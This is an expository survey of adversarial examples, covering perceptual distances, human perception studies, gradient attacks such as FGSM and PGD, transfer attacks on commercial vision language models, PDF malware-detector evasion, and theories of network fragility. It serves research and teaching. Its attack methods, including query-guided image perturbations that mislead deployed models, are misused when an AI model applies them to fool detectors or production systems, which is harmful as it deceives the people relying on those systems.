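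Undefended networks did better on these images than networks trained against attacks, though still not well. On the images at radius 0.3 that people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with people 33 per cent of the time, while a network trained against attacks of that size never did. This comparison is rough because the automated attack had changed people's labels on only 21 images. But the pattern also held at 0.4 and for ℓ0, and networks trained against larger perturbations did steadily worse.

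Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up. Even the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and small changes to each pixel barely affect that number. A network can rely on features like this and still do well on the test set. Training on rotated and shifted digits improved agreement with people, but networks trained against large perturbations still agreed with people less than an undefended network did. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image collection on which anyone had achieved robustness at large radii. Their experiment doesn't show that 8/255 is too large for CIFAR-10.

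### Taking the distance from people

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, propose replacing pixel distance with the distance used by an oracle. The oracle is whatever decides the true labels, which for photographs is usually a group of people. They split both the model and the oracle into a step that extracts features from the input and a step that makes a simple decision from those features. Each has its own distance, d₁ for the model and d₂ for the oracle, measured between features instead of pixels. An adversarial example is an input x′ that is close to x under d₂ and has the same true label, but gets a different label from the model.

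They prove that a model whose output is continuous almost everywhere in its own features is robust in this sense if and only if

d₂(x, x′) < δ₂ implies d₁(x, x′) < δ₁ for all x and x′,

where δ₁ and δ₂ are small positive thresholds. In words, whatever the oracle finds similar, the model must find similar too. It follows that a single unnecessary feature is enough to make a model vulnerable. If people ignore some feature and the model uses it, an attacker can change that feature without people seeing any difference that matters. Prach and Lampert's tiny feature, whose sign always agrees with the class, is an example. A model that uses too few features fails differently: it is robust but inaccurate. A classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust and useless.

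Wang and colleagues also conclude that the choice of norm doesn't matter if the model and the oracle use the same features. This is true only if continuity is all we require. Perturbations that shrink to zero in one norm also shrink to zero in any other, but for any particular radius the choice of norm matters a great deal.

The framework describes what a good distance would do, but nobody can write down d₂ for human vision. A distance is aligned if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because with such a distance and one labelled example per class, a nearest-neighbour classifier would never make a mistake.

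An easier option is to train a network to approximate human judgements of similarity. Researchers show people an image and two altered versions, ask which version is more similar to the original, and train the network to predict the answers. DreamSim is a distance learned this way, but it is itself a neural network, and *LipSim* (2023) shows that tiny perturbations can make it rate two images as very different when people see them as identical. *LipSim* offers an alternative with a proven limit on how much small ℓ2 perturbations can change the distance. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports better results from networks trained to resist attacks, some of which match or beat distances trained on human judgements. Both remedies define robustness with an ℓp norm, so they still depend on the kind of distance that learned distances were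 meant to replace.

For some tasks, a machine can act as the oracle. Wang and colleagues give the example of malicious PDF files, where a virtual machine opens the altered file and detects whether it still does harm. Two files then count as similar if they behave alike, however different their bytes are.

### Distances between texts

Text can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. The smallest edit replaces, inserts or deletes one character, so continuity places no restriction on a text classifier. The most common exact measure of similarity is edit distance, the number of such edits needed to turn one text into another. Some methods can prove that a classifier's label stays the same within a given edit distance.

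Edit distance matches meaning even less well than pixel distance matches appearance. In the review "The film was good", replacing "film" with "movie" takes five character edits and leaves the opinion unchanged, while inserting "not" and a space before "good" takes four and reverses it. Counting word edits doesn't distinguish the two changes, since each is then a single edit. "I enjoyed watching it" expresses much the same opinion as the original review but is further from it than either edited version.

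Another definition of similar sentences allows only replacements from a list of synonyms, which rules out inserting "not". A program can in principle list every allowed version, but a 20-word sentence with four synonyms for each word has 5²⁰ of them, or about 95 trillion. Synonym lists also ignore context, so a program may replace the "bank" of a river with "lender". Allowing paraphrases covers far more of what people mean by similar, but someone has to judge whether each paraphrase keeps the meaning, so a program can no longer calculate the distance between sentences exactly.

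Researchers can test a language model, a network trained to predict text, by asking it the same question in several wordings that should mean the same thing and counting how often the answer changes. A changed answer is an error only if the wordings are equivalent, so the result depends on who judged them. The test also needs small edits that should change the answer, because a model that ignored the question would get a perfect score on the rewordings alone. Tramèr and colleagues point to work by Kaushik and colleagues, who asked people to change the meaning of a document with as few edits as possible. A model that keeps its answer after such an edit makes the same mistake as the MNIST classifier that kept labeling a 5 as a 3.

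### Whether small changes sway people too

Giving every input in a ball around an example that example's label assumes that people would judge all those inputs the same way. For a long time, the evidence for this was mostly that people saw nothing wrong with images made to fool networks.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 38 people, who saw each image for about 63 milliseconds and had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers added perturbations of up to 32 grey levels, built to fool ten networks at once. As a control, they flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size and texture but removes its effect on networks. People made more errors with the real perturbations than with the flipped ones. In another condition, the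 limit was 40 grey levels and neither option was correct, as with an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". People then chose the attacker's class more often than chance. The researchers found that people with unlimited time generally still gave the right label.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used much smaller perturbations, from 2 to 16 grey levels. They showed people two versions of the same photograph, each perturbed towards a different wrong class, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. At 2 grey levels, people chose the version perturbed towards "cat" 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Nearly 400 people took part, and the effect was statistically reliable. A network that was not used to make the perturbations made the matching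 choice 85.3 per cent of the time.

The question was unusual, but people weren't just picking the less distorted image, because their choices shifted towards the other image when the researchers asked about the other class. People still made few errors when asked to name what was in a single image, even with perturbations of 16 grey levels. The perturbations slightly shift human judgement without changing the label, so at these sizes it remains safe to give a perturbed image the original's label.

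Researchers agree less about how similarly people and networks interpret stranger images, such as patterns of static that a network confidently labels as an object. Zhou and Firestone argue in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can predict the machine's label. Dujmović and colleagues reply in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement between people and networks is weak and falls to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and answer options.

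Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a far larger effect by using a different network to design the perturbations. They allowed an ℓ2 length of up to 30 on ImageNet-sized photographs, about 20 grey levels per value if spread evenly. Random perturbations of this size had no effect on people's labels, and those designed with an ordinary network had little. Perturbations designed with a network trained to resist attacks changed about 90 per cent of people's answers in a nine-way choice. When the researchers aimed for a particular class, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. The images appeared for 200 milliseconds, but showing them for up to 800 made little difference.

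So people, too, can be robust to nearly all perturbations of a given size but not to the worst ones. A researcher who uses random noise to check whether every input in a ball can be given the label of the input at its center may choose a ball that is much too large. The limit on perturbation size here was ten times the ℓ2 radius of 3 commonly used to train robust ImageNet networks, so the finding doesn't cast doubt on radii of that usual size.

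Robust networks do not necessarily draw their class boundaries where people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks of 4 grey levels. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the classifiers labelled differently, and ten people chose between the two labels for each picture. On the pictures where it was one of the two, each classifier agreed with people 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, which is about chance. The majority vote of the other nine people predicted a person's answer 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time.

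Choosing pictures on which classifiers disagree makes those classifiers look worse than they would on typical images. But 17 other robust classifiers, which had no part in making the pictures, agreed with individual people only 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often. Training for robustness constrains a classifier only within a small distance of photographs, and most of these pictures are presumably farther away than that.

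## Adversarial examples and how they are found

If a small perturbation changes a classifier's label for an image but not the image's true class, the classifier has made a mistake. Such mistakes are very hard to find by trying random perturbations but easy to find by following the classifier's gradient.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Let f be a classifier, x an input that it correctly labels y, and ε a radius under some norm. Then x′ = x + δ is an adversarial example for f at x if

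- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,
- every value of x′ is still legal (between 0 and 1 for an image),
- the true class of x′ is still y, and
- f(x′) ≠ y.

In a targeted attack, f(x′) must also equal a wrong class t that the attacker picked beforehand. Brau and colleagues call any search of this kind an attack, even if no enemy is involved, and observe that their analysis doesn't require intent.

An ordinary error is a wrong label that a classifier gives to an unaltered input. Researchers can count these errors directly on a test set, but not adversarial examples, which lie close to inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

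Unlike random noise, the δ of an adversarial example is computed from the model's weights or outputs. Random changes can still cause errors. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, altered each prompt at random in 200 ways, for instance with typos or different formatting, without searching for the most damaging typo. They studied tasks on which these changes lowered a language model's performance by more than 1 per cent.

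Unfamiliar data are inputs unlike those in the training set. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, did much worse on what it calls natural adversarial images. Despite the name, a failure on an unusual photograph doesn't by itself contradict the proximity assumption, because there may be no similar input that the model gets right. Some inputs have no correct label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call these "rubbish" inputs. They gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of noise, and for 98.35 per cent of them it assigned some digit a probability above one half.

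### Spam filters, PDF files and photographs

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, traces attacks on classifiers back to linear spam filters. These filters add up a weight for each word, so a spammer can evade them by disguising words typical of spam and adding words typical of legitimate email. Some researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would be harder to fool.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues tested non-linear classifiers too, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013; online copy dated 2017). A detector gives each file a score g(x), which is positive for malicious files, and the attacker wants the lowest score within a distance d_max of the original file. The attack takes a small step against the gradient of g, moves the result back to the edge of the permitted region if the step went outside it, and repeats until the score stops falling.

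They tried this on detectors of malicious PDF files that count how often each of about 100 keywords appears. Removing content can break a PDF, so they allowed only additions. Adding five to ten keywords got nearly all malicious files past a linear detector. An attacker who couldn't see inside the detector did almost as well by training a substitute on 100 files labelled by the real one.

Neural networks at first looked much more resistant because the search was failing. Their scores were so flat away from the decision boundary that the gradient could not guide the search. It began to succeed after the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones.

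Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers. For an image x and a wrong class t, they looked for the δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

An exact solution to this problem is hard to find because the label changes abruptly. They instead minimised a smoother objective, c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t). The loss is small when the network gives t a high probability, and c sets the weight on the perturbation's size. They used a standard gradient-based optimiser to find an approximate solution, and adjusted c to find a small perturbation that still produced the label t.

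One of their MNIST networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, classified every training image correctly and misclassified 1.64 per cent of test images. Perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel (about 15 grey levels, or an ℓ2 length of 1.6) reduced its accuracy on the training set to 0 per cent. People could hardly read the digits after Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 17 times as large, was added, but the network still classified 51 per cent of them correctly.

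The perturbations were much smaller on ImageNet photographs. The researchers altered photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly so that it labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, which is less than two grey levels per pixel value.

### Why the signs matter

A linear classifier shows how a chosen perturbation can change the score much more than random noise does. Suppose the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d, with one weight for each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet crop, and each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Changing one value by 1/255, a single grey level, changes the score by only 0.01/255, about 0.00004.

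If an attacker raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one, all these small shifts have the same sign:

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the signs are random, about half the shifts cancel the other half. The sum of d random terms of equal size is typically √d times one term, so the score moves by about

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

Both perturbations change every value by one grey level, so they have the same size under ℓ∞ and under ℓ2, but the aligned one typically has √d ≈ 388 times the effect. Random signs would shift the score by 0.1 or more in the harmful direction about once in 40 billion attempts. For random signs to typically shift the score by 5.9, each value would have to change by 388 grey levels, which is impossible because there are only 256.

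Goodfellow and colleagues show that if a linear model's weights have average magnitude m, and each of n input values changes by ε in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, the output shifts by εmn. This shift grows with n even though the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. Deep networks aren't linear, and how far this account explains their behaviour is a separate question, but it leads directly to a fast way of searching for adversarial examples.

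### One signed step

For a linear classifier the attacker reads the signs off the weights. For a network, the gradient with respect to the input takes their place. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed computing it once and moving every value by the full ε in the harmful direction:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)),

where J is the training loss, which rises as the network gives the correct class y a lower probability. They called this the fast gradient sign method. It costs about as much as one step of training on a single image.

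In the hand-worked network, this step lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by the same amount, and any ε above 0.0167 changes the label.

In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. After a signed step changed each value by about one grey level, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25 (about 64 grey levels), a non-linear network mislabelled 89.4 per cent of the altered test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

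For a two-class linear classifier, the signed step is exactly the most damaging perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball, because the gradient is the same everywhere. One linear classifier's error rate in telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent after a signed step of 0.25.

In a deep network the slopes change between x and x + δ, so the signs computed at x may be wrong at x + δ. A survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), cites error rates on ImageNet of about 63 to 69 per cent for signed steps of 2 to 32 grey levels. Making the step sixteen times larger added very little to the error rate, as one would expect if the gradient at x is a poor guide to the slopes farther away.

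### Many small steps

The remedy is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent or PGD, the usual way to search a ball of fixed radius. Under ℓ∞ it works like this:

1. Start at a random point in the ε-ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
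3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction given by the gradient's sign.
4. If a value is now more than ε from where it was in x, set it back to the nearest permitted value. Do the same for values below 0 or above 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, then start again from another random point if the label is still correct.

As a formula, each pass computes

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xᵗ, y))),

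where Π stands for the projection back into the ball. With a radius of 8 grey levels and steps of 2, a pixel value can reach the limit in four steps from its original setting, stay there, or turn back if its slope changes sign. A single step of size ε from x itself gives the fast gradient sign method. For a targeted attack, the program lowers the loss for the class t instead of raising the loss for y. For an ℓ2 ball, it follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.

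This procedure may not find the point in the ball with the highest loss, because the loss has many local peaks and each run climbs only one of them. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers, but the end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball. An ordinary network therefore tends to have many distinct adversarial examples around one image, and a search only has to find one of them.

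From this they conjectured that no method using only gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks in the loss than PGD did, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist. Their evidence came from networks whose gradients were informative, unlike those of the flat PDF detectors that had stopped Biggio and colleagues' first search.

### The nearest adversarial example

A fixed-radius search tests whether there is a point with a wrong label within that radius, while a minimum-distance search looks for the closest such point. Szegedy and colleagues used a minimum-distance search, and Carlini and Wagner later developed a stronger one. According to *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Carlini and Wagner reformulated the problem so that ordinary gradient descent could solve it under several norms.

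Brau and colleagues point out that the distance to the nearest adversarial example measures how far an input is from the decision boundary. Any adversarial example that a program finds shows that the boundary is at most as far away as that example. The boundary may be closer, because the program may have missed a nearer example.

In one measurement, a ResNet-56's margin on a CIFAR-10 photograph fell from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, so the decision boundary is at most about that far from the photograph. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 0.07 is about a third of a grey level per value. An attacker who has to save the picture must therefore round the changes to whole levels and check that the label is still wrong.

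### Examples that work on other models

All these searches use the model's gradients, which an outsider usually can't compute. But an adversarial example made for one model often works on another, a property called transfer.

Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks of the same design on each. They perturbed test images just enough to make the first network mislabel all of them. The second network mislabelled 5.9 per cent of these images, compared with 2.1 per cent of the unaltered ones. When they enlarged the same perturbations from an average of 0.062 per pixel to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43 per cent. With random noise of that size, the error rate was only 2.7 per cent. The smaller perturbations move images just past the first network's decision boundary, so they fail if the second network's boundary is slightly farther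 away.

The linear example shows why an attack can work with an imperfect copy of the model. If an attacker gets only 60 per cent of the signs right, the correct ones outnumber the wrong ones by 20 per cent of the total, and the score still shifts by 0.2 × 5.9 ≈ 1.2, nearly 80 times the typical effect of random signs. Adversarial examples can therefore transfer between models with different weights, as long as the signs of their gradients agree somewhat more often than chance.

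Different models often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* compares a deep network with a linear classifier on digits perturbed to fool the deep network. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. Combining models gave little protection. The researchers averaged the outputs of twelve networks trained from different random starts, and the combined classifier still mislabelled 87.9 per cent of digits perturbed to fool just one of the twelve, with ε = 0.25.

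### Models that describe images and answer questions

Many current systems take a picture and a question and answer in text. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model uses to write the answer. These systems do not choose from a fixed list of classes, so researchers count an attack as successful if the answer is wrong or if it describes a different picture that the attacker chose.

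An attacker with access to a vision language model's weights doesn't need to use the whole model to find adversarial images. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) computes gradients through the vision encoder alone, which takes much less memory and time, and the resulting images still misled several models.

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, found smaller effects when they ran PGD through two complete open models. At 8 grey levels, LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy on 500 questions about photographs fell from 87.4 to 79.0 per cent, and Llama 3.2 Vision's fell from 42.8 to 33.0. These figures are weak evidence of robustness. Llama's starting accuracy was far below the 75.2 per cent that its developer, Meta, reports, probably because of how the researchers set it up. Its accuracy under attack was also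 higher at 128 grey levels (37.4 per cent) than at 8. Every image allowed at 8 grey levels is also allowed at 128, so a good search should have lowered accuracy at least as much at 128. PGD took between 5 and 30 steps and probably missed many adversarial examples.

Transfer attacks on commercial models have been much more successful. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) paired 100 photographs with 100 unrelated target pictures. For each pair, the researchers covered parts of the photograph, asked an open model to describe what was left, and noted which parts affected the description most. They then altered the photograph in up to 300 gradient steps, using eight open vision encoders, so that the encoders would represent it like the target picture. They changed the most influential parts most, but no value by more than 16 grey levels. They never queried the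 commercial models while making the images.

They counted an attack as successful if a model's description of the altered photograph scored at least 0.3 out of 1 for similarity to its description of the target picture. They also checked the descriptions for three keywords from the target.

| Model | Successful attacks | At least one keyword | All three keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 88% | 19% |
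| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 81% | 81% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 73% | 10% |

A threshold of 0.3 is lenient, and the last column shows that the models seldom described the target in full. But an older transfer attack succeeded at most 4 per cent of the time by the same measure, so the lenient threshold doesn't explain the successes. People who checked 300 of the automatic judgements agreed with 93.7 per cent of them. The radius is twice the usual one for CIFAR-10, and the researchers report weaker results at smaller radii.

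Claude Sonnet 4.6 had looked far more robust under earlier methods. Two strong recent attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 more than 90 per cent of the time succeeded on Claude only 9 and 20 per cent of the time. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy raised the success rate to 70 per cent by concentrating the attack on the right parts of the picture, which they found by querying Claude itself 121 times per image. Letting Claude reason at length before answering didn't help much, since the version of the attack without queries still succeeded 60 per cent of the time.

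Some perturbations work on almost any picture. *CaptionFool* (2026) describes a single pattern that changes 7 of the 577 patches that certain captioning models divide an image into. Applied to different images, the pattern made the models produce a caption of the attacker's choice 94 to 96 per cent of the time. The attack limits how much of the picture changes, so its results aren't comparable with those of attacks confined to an ℓ∞ ball.

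These models also make mistakes when nobody is searching for them. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) finds that shifting a picture by a few pixels, or rewording the question without changing its meaning, often changes the answers of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Perturbations in front of a camera

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy gave the models altered image files, as did Fox and colleagues. Someone who can only place an object in front of a camera has much less control over the input. The printer, lighting, viewing angle and camera all change the pixel values, often by more than the perturbation does. A small shift can also pair each change with the wrong pixel. In the linear example, this could scramble the signs and reduce the effect of a finely detailed pattern to roughly that of random noise.

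A physical perturbation has to work across many views of the same object. An attacker can search for one by simulating different angles, distances and lighting and following the gradient averaged over them. The pattern usually has to be larger and coarser than a digital perturbation, and people can often see it. Success rates on image files therefore don't show how often a printed version would work. A proof that covers changes of up to 8 grey levels per pixel value also doesn't cover a sticker that completely changes a few hundred pixels.

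## Why trained networks change so much over short distances

A small perturbation chosen to change an ordinary network's label almost always succeeds, while much larger random ones rarely change it. With a standard 50-layer ImageNet classifier, Sutton and colleagues found small adversarial perturbations for 94.2 per cent of images. Random perturbations up to ten times as large changed the label for only 2.5 per cent of those images. A good explanation has to account for both facts. It should also explain why adversarial examples are so easy to find by following the gradient, and why examples made for one network often work on another. Researchers have proposed several explanations but have not settled on one.

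### Nearly linear functions and random weights

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are fragile because they are too linear. Designers choose units such as ReLUs because nearly linear functions are easy to train, and they tune more curved units to stay in their nearly linear range. In a linear function of many inputs, tiny input changes that match the signs of the weights add up to a large change in the output, as in the earlier example with 150,528 weights, so the function doesn't have to be irregular to change this much over a short distance.

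If this is right, a plain linear classifier should be at least as fragile as a deep network. On MNIST, a signed step of 0.25 gave a linear classifier an error rate of 99.9 per cent, compared with 89.4 per cent for the deep network. Training on images with random noise should also help very little, because random signs cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues trained the deep network with two kinds of noise, and its error rates on adversarial examples were 86.2 and 90.4 per cent.

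Less linear models should resist attacks better, but the results were mixed. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near particular points, still mislabelled 55.4 per cent of the altered digits, though with low confidence. Such networks also generalize poorly. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models with enough curvature to resist attacks, all of them had high error even on their training data. They concluded that there is a tension between making models easy to train and making them resistant to small perturbations.

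But linearity can't be the whole cause, because a linear function with a small gradient is robust. Some researchers have trained networks that are nearly linear around each input and still resist single-step attacks. The remaining question is why an ordinary network's gradient is so large compared with its score.

Trained networks change so much over short distances partly because they are already this steep before training. For example, a linear function might have a weight vector of length 1 pointing in a random direction, and an input x of length √d, where d is the number of input values. Almost none of x's length lies along the weight vector, so the score is typically about 1 or −1. Moving x by about 1 in the right direction flips the score's sign. That distance is only 1/√d of x's length, or 1.8 per cent for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26 per cent for an ImageNet one.

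Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, prove that deep networks with random weights behave in much the same way. They consider a ReLU network with a fixed number of layers, independent normally distributed weights and a single output, whose sign is the label. No layer may be extremely narrow compared with the widest. Then for any fixed input x other than zero, with probability at least 1 − δ, a step along the gradient flips the sign, and its length is at most

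C · √(log(1/δ)/d) · ‖x‖,

where C depends only on the number of layers. The proof works by showing that the gradient hardly changes within a fairly large ball around x, so the network is close to a random linear function there. The result needs some limit on depth. If the number of layers grows as a power of d, a random network is almost constant and has no adversarial examples.

Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed many other non-linear functions in place of the ReLU. They needed the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient.

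A random network hasn't learned anything, so the sign of its output isn't a correct or incorrect label. The theorems show that networks are normally steep before training, and that training would have to remove this steepness. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks keep this nearly linear behaviour.

### Patterns that predict the label but that people don't see

Ilyas and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the cause lies in the data. They divide the patterns that help to predict a label into robust ones, which remain predictive under small perturbations, and non-robust ones, which small perturbations can reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses both kinds. People don't notice the non-robust patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them looks like noise.

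Their best-known evidence is an experiment with deliberately wrong labels. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe a simplified version with two classes, cats and guacamole:

1. Train a network on correctly labelled pictures.
2. Perturb every training picture slightly so that this network assigns it to the other class.
3. Label each perturbed picture with that other class. To a person, every label is now wrong.
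4. Train a new network, starting from fresh random weights, on these pictures and labels only.
5. Test the new network on ordinary, unperturbed pictures.

The new network has good accuracy. It classifies many cats correctly, although every training picture that looked like a cat had the label "guacamole". If it had learned from the visible shapes, it would have classified cats as guacamole.

In Prach and Lampert's artificial data, the sign of one tiny feature always matches the class. An attack on a network that uses this feature flips the feature's sign, and each altered input is then relabelled to match the flipped sign. A second network trained on these relabelled inputs can learn to use the same feature and so classify ordinary inputs correctly.

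The experiment rules out the simple explanation that adversarial perturbations exploit random quirks of a single network. What the second network learned from the perturbations also works on ordinary pictures, so it must be present in them too. But the first network was used to make the perturbations, so the second may partly be copying how the first divides up images. The result therefore doesn't show how many adversarial examples depend on patterns that any accurate network would find.

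Shamir and colleagues object that it is unclear what makes one pattern more robust than another, and they explain the result geometrically. Suppose the first network's decision boundary passes a small distance ε below every cat and ε above every guacamole. The attack moves each picture 2ε toward and across the boundary, so the picture ends up ε beyond it and gets the label for that side. A new network that separates the moved pictures by their new labels will put its boundary in almost the same place as the first network's, so it will also classify the original pictures correctly. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't necessarily contradict Ilyas and colleagues' explanation.

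### Distances in high dimensions

If the cause were purely geometrical, every classifier with a few errors would have adversarial examples, whatever it had learned. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a task for which this is true. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must predict which sphere the point is on.

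"Adversarial Spheres" describes a ReLU network trained on 50 million points to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million new points. A search restricted to the inner sphere, where the true class is always the same, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

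Gilmer and colleagues then proved a limit that applies to any classifier. If it mislabels a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed value exceeds with probability μ. An error rate of 1 per cent corresponds to 2.33 standard deviations, which gives a distance of 0.10 in 500 dimensions. To double that distance, the error rate has to fall to about 1 in 600,000.

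Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any equator. Even if all of a network's errors form a single cap around one pole, a cap covering 1 per cent of the surface must reach almost to the equator, so most other points are close to an error. In 60 networks of three different designs, the measured distances to the nearest error were close to the largest possible for their error rates.

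Photographs don't behave like this. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains about 1 per cent of MNIST digits and lies an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the rest. A classifier that made errors only in that region would be very robust. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent, the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows errors about five times farther away than this network's, a gap that Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge.

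*Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, by Shafahi and colleagues, replaces the spheres with a more general assumption. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) treats each class as a cloud of points in the cube of all possible images, with values between 0 and 1. Let U be the cloud's greatest density, on a scale where images spread evenly over the cube have density 1. For an ℓ2 radius ε of 1 or more, a summary from the University of Maryland gives the following lower limit on the chance that a random image of the class is either mislabelled or within ε of an image that the classifier puts in another class:

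1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2π).

With U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.3 per cent. But the result is useful only if the density is low, and in high dimensions it can be enormous. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 class stayed within a range covering 90 per cent of the scale, the greatest density would be at least (1/0.9)^3,072, or more than 10¹⁴⁰. The formula would then guarantee nothing until ε reached about 10, which is some seventy times the common radius of 36/255. Spread evenly, a change of that size would shift each value by roughly 46 grey levels. Real photographs are probably much more concentrated, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

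According to the University of Maryland summary, the density grows with dimension for very simple image classes, but experiments suggest that complex classes may have much lower densities.

Another problem is that Shafahi and colleagues' theorem counts any changed prediction as an adversarial example, whether or not the new prediction is wrong. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes this kind of definition from those that require the new prediction to be wrong. Because the theorem requires only a change, it applies to any way of dividing images into classes, including the way people do it. If its conditions held for photographs at the usual radii, most photographs would be very close to one that people label differently. People's labels almost never change at those radii, so the conditions must fail there. At much larger radii the theorem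 might apply to people as well, since carefully designed perturbations of ℓ2 length 30 do change their answers.

### Directions that the training data leave free

Photographs occupy very little of the space of possible images. If a trained network behaves badly only in the unoccupied part, its accuracy on photographs won't reveal this. Shamir and colleagues base their account of adversarial examples on this observation. They assume that natural images lie on or near a curved surface, or manifold, with ten to a hundred times fewer dimensions than the space around it.

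On their account, training first moves the decision boundary close to the whole image surface. It then forms shallow dimples in the boundary, so that the boundary passes just below the training images of one class and just above those of the other. Shallow dimples are easier to learn than deep ones, and they can separate the classes because the network has a steep gradient at right angles to the surface. An adversarial perturbation moves an image off the surface and across the nearby boundary. The perturbation looks like noise because it points away from every natural image, including those of the target class.

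Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in networks with two or three inputs. In a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they found that the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further, as the account predicts.

They also split adversarial perturbations into a part along the image surface and a part perpendicular to it. To approximate the surface, they used a second network that compresses and reconstructs images. The perpendicular part alone nearly changed the label, while the part along the surface barely changed the scores. When they restricted an attack to the surface, it needed a much larger perturbation and made visible changes, such as shortening an aeroplane's wings to resemble a bird.

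This explanation does not account for every case. In the two-spheres task, Gilmer and colleagues found adversarial examples on the data surface itself. However, the sphere has 499 of the 500 available dimensions, so it hardly fits the assumption that the data have far fewer dimensions than the space. Shamir and colleagues also leave open why adversarial examples transfer between networks, though they suggest that the shared image surface may be part of the reason.

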